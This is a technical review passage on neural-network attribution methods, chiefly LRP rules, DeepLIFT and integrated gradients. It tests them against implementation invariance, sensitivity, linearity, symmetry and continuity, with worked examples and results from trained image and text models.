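Including the bias doesn't guarantee invariance on such networks either. The sigmoid of x equals ½ + ½·tanh(x/2), so a network can compute it with one sigmoid neuron or with one tanh neuron and a bias of ½. At x = 2 the output is 0.881. LRP assigns all of it to x in the sigmoid network, but in the tanh network it assigns 0.5 to the bias and 0.381 to x. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also assigns 0.381 to x.

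### The ε, γ, αβ and z⁺ rules

Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network, because it inherits the noisy gradients of deep networks. They list several alternatives. The ε rule adds a constant to the size of the divisor:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

The constant ε absorbs some relevance, and the fraction is largest where zₖ is small because the contributions are weak or cancel each other out. The bias also absorbs some. If ε is very large, almost no relevance reaches the features.

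The γ rule increases the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing. Writing w⁺ for w if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ xⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / [bₖ + γbₖ⁺ + Σᵢ xᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)] · Rₖ

so a positive bias is amplified along with the weights. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule.

The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · zⱼₖ⁺/zₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻/zₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

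Here zₖ⁺ is the total of the positive contributions to neuron k, plus the bias if it is positive, and zₖ⁻ is the corresponding negative total. A bias therefore shares only in the part that has its own sign. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, which merely reverses the sign of β.)

With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive part remains. This is the z⁺ rule, which the γ rule approaches as γ grows:

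Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ⁺/zₖ⁺) · Rₖ

A negative bias has no influence on the z⁺ rule, while a positive one takes relevance away from the features.

People often use different rules for different layers of the same network. Samek and colleagues suggest ε for fully connected layers and γ or αβ for convolutional layers, where they find each pixel's positive or negative effect hard to identify. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying z⁺ in every hidden layer. In a network that classifies tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the αβ rule to the convolutional layers and the ε rule, with ε = 1, to the fully connected layer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says researchers should justify the rule they choose for each layer.

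### Testing the rules on equivalent networks

Reordering the neurons makes no difference to LRP, but the other rewritings from the section on implementation invariance are harder tests. The table applies two of them to the two-neuron network at (2, 1): scaling h₁ up by a factor of 10, and adding two copies of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with outgoing weights of +5 and −5. The last two columns repeat the comparison of f and g at (3, 1). All values are calculated by hand from the formulas above. When all contributions to a neuron have the same sign, the αβ rule would divide zero by zero, so those contributions get all the neuron's relevance.

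| Rule | Original | h₁ scaled up | Cancelling pair added | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias included | 14, −2 | 14, −2 | 14, −2 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Basic, bias left out | 14, −2 | 14, −2 | 14, −2 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 13.44, −1.92 | 13.78, −2.01 | 13.44, −1.92 | 2.64, −0.83 | 2.60, −0.83 |
| γ = 1 | 12.29, −0.29 | 12.29, −0.29 | 10.64, 1.36 | 1.5, −0.25 | 1.6, −0.33 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 20, −8 | 20, −8 | 18.67, −6.67 | 2, −0.5 | 4, −1 |
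| z⁺ | 11, 1 | 11, 1 | 9.33, 2.67 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The ε rule fails the scaling test because ε stays fixed while the sums change. In the original network, the sum inside h₁ is 3, so an ε of 0.1 absorbs about 3% of the relevance. After scaling, the sum is 30 and the same ε absorbs 0.3%. The size of the effect depends on how large ε is relative to the sums. With ε = 0.001, which Samek and colleagues use in part of one experiment, x₁ gets 13.994 before scaling and 13.998 after. With ε = 1, it gets 9.7 before and 12.1 after. Making ε proportional to |zₖ| would solve the scaling problem, but each extra layer would then absorb a fixed fraction of the relevance, so the result would depend on the network's depth.

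The cancelling pair changes the results of the γ, αβ and z⁺ rules. Under the γ rule, it also changes the sign of x₂'s attribution. The z⁺ rule gives f and g the same attributions, so comparing only f and g would not reveal that this rule depends on the implementation.

Networks that multiply computed values need further rules. For LSTMs, Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide the relevance of a product between a gate, which controls how much information passes, and the signal it controls. One gives everything to the signal, another splits it equally, and the third splits it in proportion to the two values. Equal splitting gave different attributions for the two groupings of x₁x₂x₃ in an earlier section, and You and colleagues suspect that standard attention in transformers is also affected. Proportional splitting also depends on the grouping. At the values 2, 3 and 4, it gives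 (5.76, 8.64, 9.6) if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, and (3.43, 8.82, 11.76) if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

### Why separating positive and negative contributions causes trouble

Rewriting a network without changing its function often preserves the sum inside a neuron but changes the sum's positive and negative parts. For example, adding two copies of a hidden neuron that contribute +15 and −15 leaves the sum unchanged but increases the size of both parts by 15. The basic rule gives the copies relevances of 15 and −15, which cancel in the next step because both copies divide their relevance between x₁ and x₂ in the same way. The z⁺ rule gives the positive copy 6.67 and the negative copy nothing, so there is no negative relevance to cancel the 6.67.

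With larger weights, a cancelling pair can move the credit almost anywhere, as it does in the image classifier from *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. We add two copies of ReLU(x₂) to the original two-neuron network, with outgoing weights of +1,188 and −1,188. The positive contributions to the output are now 9, 3 and 1,188, so the z⁺ rule gives the positive copy 99% of the score. The attributions to (x₁, x₂) change from (11, 1) to (0.11, 11.89), although raising x₂ slightly would lower the score.

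The z⁺ rule's errors are bounded, at least when no neuron has a positive bias and the inputs and the score are positive. The attributions then can't be negative and always add up to the score, so at worst the rule assigns the whole score to the wrong features. DeepLIFT's errors can be arbitrarily large, and so can those of the basic rule with the bias left out, because it gives f and g the same attributions as DeepLIFT.

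Ordinary engineering choices, such as how a network computes a maximum, can have a similar effect. Max-pooling layers usually pass all their relevance to the largest input, so inputs a = 5 and b = 3 get attributions of 5 and 0. If the network instead computes the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b), the basic rule still gives 5 and 0, but the z⁺ rule gives 2 to a and 3 to b, although b has no effect on the output.

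The batch normalization example from the section on implementation invariance computed 4x − 5 either in a single layer or in two layers, as z = 2x + 1 followed by 2z − 7. At x = 3, the z⁺ rule gives x all the relevance in the single-layer version, but in the two-layer version the bias of +1 receives a seventh of it. The basic rule gives x the same relevance in both versions, whether or not it includes the biases.

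Looking at positive and negative contributions separately can still be useful. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a hypothetical neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Chest pain (x₁ = 1) raises the risk, but pain that worsens with breathing (x₂ = 1) makes a cardiac cause less likely. When both symptoms are present, the sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero and gradient-based methods give both symptoms zero credit. In the multilayer networks they tested, an average of 49% of neurons had conflicts that gradient-based methods missed.

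The αβ rule doesn't help here, because a score of zero leaves no relevance to divide. Dejl and colleagues propose CAFE, which reports positive influences, negative influences and the effects of biases as separate scores, so there is no need to decide where the bias's share should go. However, whether positive and negative influences conflict inside a neuron depends on the implementation, and rewriting the network can add or remove such a conflict without changing the function.

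### LRP and the sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP and DeepLIFT both address the sensitivity problem of gradients by using a baseline and taking a large, discrete step. This claim holds for DeepLIFT but not for the LRP rules above. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with the baseline 0, the ReLU outputs zero, so the score of 1 comes entirely from the bias of the output neuron. If the bias is included, the basic rule assigns the whole score to the bias and none to x. If the bias is left out, the rule divides zero by zero, and adding any ε to the divisor makes the result zero.

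The γ, αβ and z⁺ rules fail for the same reason. They divide relevance according to each neuron's output times its weight. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so it receives no relevance, even if it was active at the baseline and switching it off caused the whole change in the score.

For Sensitivity(b), consider a network that computes

F = x₁ + 3·ReLU(x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₂)

This equals x₁, so x₂ should get nothing. At the input (1, 1), the basic rule gives x₂ zero, but the z⁺ rule gives it 0.75, the γ rule (γ = 1) gives it 0.6, and the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) gives it 0.5. Sarpong and Commey acknowledge that some LRP rules credit features that have no effect. The basic rule without the bias passes this test but fails on x₃ + f − g, where it gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of −0.5 and 0.5 at the input (3, 1, 1).

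On ReLU networks with biases, the verdicts are:

| Rule | Implementation invariance | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Attributions add up to F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias included | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Basic, bias left out | No | No | No | Yes, unless a divisor is zero |
| ε | No, but close if ε is small | No | No, but close if ε is small | No |
| γ | No | No | No | No |
| αβ with β above zero | No | No | No | No |
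| z⁺ | No | No | No | Only if no bias is positive |

The basic rule with the bias included fails two of these tests, both because of biases. Hesse and colleagues therefore remove the biases from the network. As the previous section explained, gradient × input then equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline, so it satisfies completeness and both parts of the sensitivity axiom with a single gradient calculation. They found that removing the biases had only a minor effect on accuracy in two application domains.

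The restriction rules out some functions, such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Doubling the input of a bias-free ReLU network always doubles its output, but this function equals 1 at both x = 1 and x = 2. Removing the biases also doesn't stop the γ, αβ and z⁺ rules from failing when neurons cancel, since the two-neuron network on which they failed had no biases.

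## How much do the violations matter in trained networks, and can they be repaired?

The counterexamples so far have only a few neurons. A method could fail on all of them and still give nearly the same heatmap for every version of a real network that engineers are likely to produce. Experiments on trained networks suggest that the size of the effect depends on how the network is rewritten. Deliberately adding two neurons can move nearly all of LRP's credit to pixels that have no effect on the score. Merging batch normalization layers, which engineers do routinely, usually changes LRP's heatmaps much less, although on one common architecture it doubled a standard measure of heatmap quality.

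### Two extra neurons in VGG19

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele test attribution methods on VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier. They arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, run each one through the convolutional layers separately, and compute a class score from the features of one photograph alone. The other three can't influence that score, so any credit they receive is an error. LRP and the gradient-based methods make no such errors on this network.

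The researchers then insert a linear layer just before the classification layers. Most of its neurons copy the features of the connected photograph. Two extra neurons compute S and −S, where S is the sum of the features of the three disconnected photographs. Both feed the next layer with the same weight w, so their contributions, wS and −wS, cancel, and the inserted layer doesn't change the score for any input.

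The z⁺ rule, which credits only positive contributions, ignores the −wS. If the connected features make positive contributions of P to a neuron in the next layer, the neuron that computes S receives this fraction of the relevance:

wS / (P + wS)

When S equals P, a weight w of 9 gives S 90% of the relevance, and a weight of 99 gives it 99%. That relevance can only flow to the disconnected photographs, which receive nearly all the credit in Rao and colleagues' example heatmaps. They report no average over many images, but S's share approaches 1 for any image as w grows, provided S is positive. Because the credited pixels can't affect the score, the result also violates Sensitivity(b).

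Nobody would add such a pair by accident, so the experiment shows how far someone could manipulate a heatmap but gives little evidence of how often heatmaps go wrong in practice. But z⁺ is a popular rule, and it did very well in another of the researchers' tests, which used an ordinary, fully connected grid of four classes and measured how much of the positive credit for a class fell on the right photograph. LRP with z⁺ in the convolutional layers beat every other method at every depth they compared. The γ rule with γ at 0.01 or below, which treats positive and negative contributions almost equally, did poorly.

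Their explanation is that relevance is already in the right place near the output, and a rule that ignores negative contributions preserves its sign down to the pixels. If so, z⁺ produces tidy heatmaps for the same reason that the extra neurons can distort them.

A method can also break Sensitivity(b) on this grid without any rewriting. Grad-CAM weights the features of the last convolutional layer by gradients averaged over the whole image. When a disconnected photograph showed the same class as the connected one, Grad-CAM assigned attribution to both, because averaging removes any trace of which photograph the gradient came from.

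### Batch normalization: skipping or merging

LRP originally had no rule for batch normalization, and some implementations skipped the layer, passing its relevance through unchanged. This can give a different answer from merging the layer into its neighbour. Suppose batch normalization turns x₁ = 4 into 4 − 3 = 1 and x₂ = 1 into 2 × 1 = 2, and the next neuron adds the results to get 3. If we skip the layer, the contributions are 1 and 2, so x₁ gets a relevance of 1 and x₂ gets 2. If we merge it, the neuron computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, with contributions of 4 and 2 from the inputs. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative bias and divides the relevance of 3 in proportion to these contributions, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 1.

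Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) compared the two options on small image classifiers in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Merging increased the contrast between object and background for a network that sorts photographs into ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, especially when the background was not uniform. It made little difference for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, apart from paler regions inside the loops of 0s and 9s.

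They judged the heatmaps by eye and assumed that a good one highlights what a person would look at. This shows that the heatmaps changed, but it is weak evidence that they improved. Merging also failed to fix the heatmaps for the digit networks that had only fully connected layers. With either option, these highlighted the whole centre of the image, although the networks classified more than 97% of the digits correctly.

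Pahde and colleagues applied LRP to four standard networks before and after canonization, which here means merging the batch normalization layers into their neighbours. They used photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives two of their scores, and higher is better for both. The first is the share of relevance that falls inside a box drawn around the object. The second, called faithfulness, measures how far the class score drops as they blur the image region by region, starting with the most relevant.

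| Network | Inside the box, z⁺ | Inside the box, αβ (α = 2) | Faithfulness, z⁺ | Faithfulness, αβ (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

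Canonization mostly helped, greatly on DenseNet but hardly at all on ResNet-18 under z⁺. With a mixture of the ε and z⁺ rules, it increased the relevance inside the box on all four networks. EfficientNet got worse on several measures. Heatmaps also became much more stable under small input changes on DenseNet, but slightly less stable for two of the three LRP variants on VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

Both scores have the weaknesses described in the first section, but the table is evidence of a violation whether or not the scores measure quality. Canonization doesn't change the network's predictions, so a method that satisfied implementation invariance would have the same score on both sides of every arrow. Equal scores don't prove that the heatmaps match, because different heatmaps can have the same average score.

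Pahde and colleagues left integrated gradients out of the comparison because canonization doesn't affect it. They also left out guided backpropagation, which isn't implementation invariant in general but alters the signal only at the ReLUs, and these don't change when two linear steps are merged.

### The limits of canonization

Canonization needs no retraining, and LRP still takes about one backward pass. Most of the effort goes into working out how to rewrite each architecture.

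If batch normalization comes directly after a convolution, as in VGG and ResNet, merging the two takes two lines of algebra. If it comes before the convolution, zero padding prevents an exact merge at the edges of the image. The padding is added after the normalization step, so the merged bias would have to be different near the border, but a standard convolutional layer uses the same bias for a channel at every position.

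DenseNet is harder still because there is no single earlier layer to merge the batch normalization with. Each block reads the outputs of many earlier blocks, then applies batch normalization, a ReLU and a convolution, in that order. Pahde and colleagues therefore swap the normalization and the ReLU. For example, if the normalization computes 2x − 2, the ReLU outputs max(0, 2x − 2). Replacing any x below 1 with 1 and then computing 2x − 2 gives the same result. The normalization is now next to the convolution and can merge with it.

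The swap can make LRP give relevance to a neuron that was inactive in the original network. At x = 0, the original neuron outputs zero, so it gets no relevance. In the rewritten network it outputs 1. If its weight in the next layer was 1, it now contributes 2. A bias of −2 cancels this contribution, but the z⁺ rule ignores the bias. DenseNet still gained the most from canonization, so this doesn't seem to hurt the scores. However, the standard form is only one of many equivalent forms, and nothing guarantees that LRP's attributions for it are the right ones.

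Canonization also removes only the differences that its designers anticipated. The networks f and g from the earlier sections contain no batch normalization, so it would leave both unchanged and their attributions would still differ. The extra layer in the VGG19 trick is linear, so a program that merged all adjacent linear layers would give each disconnected feature a weight of w − w = 0 and undo the manipulation. But someone could put a ReLU after the extra layer and let two identical neurons compute ReLU(S), with outgoing weights of w and −w. The function would stay the same, because the features come out of a ReLU and are never negative, but the layers would no longer merge. The program would then need another rule to find duplicate neurons.

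The choice of network form even affects which rule looks best. Pahde and colleagues tested 2,592 configurations of VGG-13, using six values of γ in each of four groups of layers, with and without canonization. The most faithful γ for the earliest layers depended strongly on whether they had canonized the network, so a setting tuned on one version may be a poor choice for an equivalent one.

### Products in transformers

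Merging batch normalization doesn't help with transformers, which generally use a different kind of normalization and also multiply computed values together. An attention head computes three matrices from its input, called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and combines them in two products with a softmax between them:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Here d is the length of each key. Each row of A contains the weights that one position gives to all the positions, and O is the output.

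AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, sends half of the attention output O's relevance to the attention weights A and half to the values V. It passes A's half back through the softmax, then splits the result equally between the queries Q and the keys K. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to V and none to Q or K.

The equal split depends on the grouping, as in the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4. A rule like CP-LRP's, which always treats the left factor as constant, gives (0, 0, 24) with either grouping. But it breaks Sensitivity(a), because x₁ gets nothing even when it is the only feature that has changed. The result also depends on the order of the factors, since writing the product as x₃x₂x₁ would give all the credit to x₁.

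To see how much grouping matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small networks with the same weights and linear attention, which has no softmax. One computes QKᵀ first and the other KᵀV first. Both classify handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with about 85% accuracy. The researchers correlated the two networks' attributions across pixels and compared them with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one pixel is set to zero.

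| Method | Correlation between the two groupings | Correlation with leave-one-out, for each grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37, −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07, −0.07 |

A correlation of 0.79 means that the two AttnLRP heatmaps are similar but clearly different. The other figures are harder to interpret, partly because leave-one-out isn't a correct reference either. It fails on saturated outputs, as occlusion does. You et al. also scaled every map to sum to one. If a map's total is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of every pixel, which might explain part of the negative correlation for integrated gradients.

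This experiment has no direct equivalent in a standard transformer, because the softmax sits between the two products and regrouping them would change the function. You and colleagues acknowledge this, and their suspicion about standard attention remains untested.

For standard attention, they instead compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model, using it to classify film reviews. The SST dataset contains short texts and IMDB longer ones. The deletion gap in the table is how much higher the model's score stays when the least relevant words are removed first than when the most relevant words are removed first, so a larger gap is better.

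| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does on the short texts, and about equally well on the long ones. You et al. attribute the gap to how AttnLRP handles the softmax. Skipping the softmax in only the last six layers raised AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out on SST from 0.22 to 0.55, while skipping it in only the first six raised it to 0.29.

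The softmax rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the current input, so it has the same saturation problem as attribution patching. You et al. describe a related error for a head that spreads its attention evenly, where the slope is also a poor predictor of the effect of removing a whole word.

The BERT results compare different rules on the same network, so none of them tests implementation invariance. They still make it hard to argue that an invariant method is always the better choice. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom but came last on every measure, and on IMDB the words it ranked highest mattered less than those it ranked lowest.

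### DeepLIFT often agrees with integrated gradients

For DeepLIFT, the evidence from trained networks is more reassuring than the counterexamples. Ancona and colleagues compared its Rescale rule with integrated gradients on several tasks and found it was usually a good approximation, especially on simple models. This fits the earlier results that the two methods agree exactly on networks with one hidden layer, and on ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for equivalent networks, so DeepLIFT can't vary much between them if it stays close to integrated gradients on each one. However, the comparison covered networks as people normally build them, and adding copies of f − g to any of them could still make DeepLIFT's error as large as we like.

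The two methods diverged on recurrent networks such as LSTMs, whose gates multiply computed values together. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 2. Their version of DeepLIFT replaces the slopes of the ReLUs but uses ordinary derivatives for the product. The first ReLU has a multiplier of 2/3 and the product multiplies its output by 1, so x₁ receives 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2. The second ReLU has a multiplier of 1 and the product multiplies its output by 2, so x₂ receives 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The attributions total 4, twice the actual change in output, so this version of DeepLIFT isn't even complete here.

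The product rule from the section on discrete gradients restores completeness and attributes 1 to each feature. Integrated gradients gives the same total but attributes 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, because the first factor stays at zero for the first third of the path while the second is already rising.

### The cost of using an invariant method

Integrated gradients doesn't require rewriting the network, but it needs many gradient calculations instead of one. Hesse and colleagues found that it converged after about 128 on their image networks. That may be acceptable for a single explanation, but it is a much bigger problem when attributions are part of training, for example when developers penalise a network for relying on features they don't want it to use. The attributions then have to be recomputed at every training step, and Hesse and colleagues cite a report that integrated gradients made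 training thirty times slower.

Plain gradient × input is no substitute for integrated gradients on ordinary networks. Hesse and colleagues found that the two differed by an average of 79% to 98% on three ImageNet classifiers. The basic LRP rule with the bias included is no substitute either, since it matches gradient × input on ReLU networks.

Their own solution is to remove the biases, which makes the two methods equal when the baseline is zero. They prove a more general result. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ. At the point αx on the path, each derivative is then αᵏ⁻¹ times its value at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so

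IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

A ReLU network without biases has k = 1, so dividing by k leaves gradient × input unchanged. The product x₁x₂x₃ has k = 3. Gradient × input gives each feature 24, and dividing by 3 gives 8, which matches the integrated gradients result from earlier.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five predictions, and how much gradient × input differed from integrated gradients.

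| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. There was also almost no loss on a second task, predicting from medical records whether a person would be alive ten years later. On that task, Hesse and colleagues compared their method with expected gradients, which uses random sampling to estimate an integral like the one in integrated gradients. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples per training step to be as useful in training as their method, and slightly outperformed it with more. For ResNet-50, training with 32 samples would take about 130 times as long as training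 with their method.

Dimming an image scales all of a bias-free network's class scores equally, so the predicted class stays the same. An ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy as the contrast fell, while the bias-free version lost none.

The main drawback is that one has to train the network without biases, so the method can't repair the explanation of an existing model that has them. The method also fixes the baseline at zero, so a feature whose value is zero, such as a black pixel, gets no credit even if the network relies on it. Hesse and colleagues recommend first checking whether a model can do without biases, since they can't guarantee that the loss in accuracy will be small.

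The approach also excludes networks whose output doesn't scale with the input, such as those that use sigmoid activations. This includes standard transformers, because doubling the queries and keys changes the softmax attention weights. In these networks, removing the biases isn't enough to make a single gradient calculation equal integrated gradients.

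## Which other axioms are used, and how do the methods compare on them?

Integrated gradients and the Itoh–Abe method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time in a fixed order, both satisfy sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness. But for the firm whose foreign spending rose by 86, integrated gradients attributes 15.08 of the rise to the exchange rate, while Itoh–Abe attributes 30. Researchers have proposed further axioms to choose between such methods.

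### Linearity

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, state linearity as follows. For any functions F and G and any numbers α and β,

attribution of (αF + βG) = α · (attribution of F) + β · (attribution of G)

Linearity requires that if a bank averages the scores of two credit models, the explanation of the average is the average of the two explanations. This rules out giving the whole change in a model's output to whichever feature has the largest effect on its own. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), that rule gives x₁ the whole 5-point change in 3x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ the whole 2-point change in 2x₂. Linearity therefore requires 5 points for x₁ and 2 for x₂ in the sum of these functions, 3x₁ + 4x₂, but the rule gives all 7 to x₂.

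Hesse and colleagues defend linearity by arguing that understanding a model involves being able to predict its behaviour. The axiom covers only models whose scores are added, so it doesn't apply to models combined by voting.

For methods that depend on the implementation, we can define linearity by running the two networks side by side and adding their outputs. DeepLIFT is linear in this sense, and the f − g argument used against it applies to every other such method. Any method that is linear in this sense and satisfies Sensitivity(b) must therefore also be implementation invariant.

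### Symmetry preservation

Symmetry preservation requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping their values never changes F and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. For F = x₁x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2. Itoh–Abe violates the axiom because it switches x₁ first, which leaves F at 0, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

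The symmetry axiom seldom applies to a real prediction, because swapping two pixels usually changes the model's score for at least one image. It is mainly used to exclude methods that arbitrarily favour some features, such as those that add features in a fixed order.

Integrated gradients satisfies symmetry wherever the derivatives exist, but when features are equal, the whole path can lie on a kink, where they don't. For example, the maximum of x₁ and x₂ can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the ReLU's input is zero along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software usually sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, which gives x₁ a credit of 0 and x₂ a credit of 1. Writing the function as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) reverses the result. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose slope at zero is 1/2, gives each feature a credit of 1/2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the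 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that integrated gradients for ReLU and max networks coincide with those for softplus approximations.

### Changing the units

Affine scale invariance requires that attributions stay the same when we measure a feature in different units. Suppose a model outputs twice the temperature in degrees Celsius, with a baseline of 10 and an input of 20. The temperature gets an attribution of 2 × (20 − 10) = 20. In Fahrenheit, the baseline is 50 and the input is 68, and the model rewritten to take Fahrenheit has a slope of 2/1.8. The attribution is (68 − 50) × 2/1.8, which is again 20.

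The plain gradient fails this test because it drops from 2 to 1.11. Gradient × input also fails, rising from 40 to 75.6, because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

If T is the conversion, the formal condition is

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F∘T⁻¹)

where A is the attribution method and F∘T⁻¹ converts the feature back to its old units before applying F. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that two earlier papers wrote F∘T by mistake. The model would then convert 68 a second time and treat the result, 154.4, as a Celsius temperature.

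The axiom rules out some methods that preserve symmetry. One such method raises all the features at the same speed and stops each when it reaches its final value. For x₁x₂ at (1, 2), both features rise to 1 together and get 1/2 credit each, then x₂ rises alone and gets another 1, so the attributions are (0.5, 1.5). If we double the unit of x₂, the function becomes 2x₁x₂ and the input becomes (1, 1). The two features now rise together throughout, and the attributions change to (1, 1).

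Hesse and colleagues propose a related axiom, nonnegative homogeneity. It requires that multiplying the input and the baseline by the same positive number, with the network unchanged, also multiplies the attributions by that number. A complete method can satisfy this only if the network's output scales in the same way, and the output of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) does not. The axiom therefore suits their networks, which have no biases, better than networks in general.

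### Shifting the inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose input invariance, the axiom that a transformation of the inputs should not change the explanation if it makes no difference to the model. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel.

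The second network needs no retraining, because changing the biases in its first layer cancels the shift. If a neuron computes w · x + b and we add m to every input, changing the bias to b − w · m keeps the sum the same. The later layers receive the same values as before, so both networks have an accuracy of 98.3%. The networks give the same output when the second one's input is the first one's plus m, but not when both receive the same input. They are therefore not functionally equivalent, and implementation invariance does not cover this case.

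A network with one neuron and two pixels, one black and one white, shows what can go wrong:

| | Original | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3) |
| Input | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

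The trained networks behaved the same way. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for both networks, while gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different ones. Integrated gradients with a black baseline (the lowest pixel value in the data) also produced identical heatmaps, as did PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from how the data vary.

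Kindermans and colleagues then added a picture of a checkered box to every image, which shifted each pixel by a different amount. The box appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps with either baseline, although it did not affect the predictions. Of the methods with a reference point, only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the input. In the second network a vector of zeros is a white image, so one heatmap is computed against black and the other against white, and they should differ. Affine scale invariance makes this precise, because it applies a change of units to both the input and the baseline, and a shift is a change of units that moves only the zero point. The same reply covers the checkered box. That shift turns a black image into the box, and with the box as the baseline, integrated gradients gives the original heatmap.

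This is a good defence of integrated gradients, but it doesn't apply to gradient × input or LRP in their usual forms, which fix the baseline at zero. The experiment is also a useful warning about software defaults. Many image pipelines first subtract an average colour from each pixel, so zero represents that colour rather than black.

Networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if their weights differ. Kindermans and colleagues are therefore wrong to add that plain gradients would also fail for networks with different weights but identical predictions, though the claim is true of guided backpropagation.

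### Continuity

An attribution method is continuous if a small enough change in the input always produces a small change in the attributions. A stricter version, Lipschitz stability, limits the change in the attributions to a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Gradients of ReLU networks break both. As x rises past 1, the slope of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) drops from 1 to 0, so gradient × input falls from nearly 1 to 0 while the output hardly changes.

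Sarpong and Commey mark integrated gradients as continuous. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the method is also Lipschitz, a stronger property, when the network is smooth. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a pixel's attribution changes by at most (M + L/2) times the change in the input, where M is the largest absolute value of the network's derivative with respect to that pixel and L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's gradient. They also show that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz if the network contains ReLUs or max functions.

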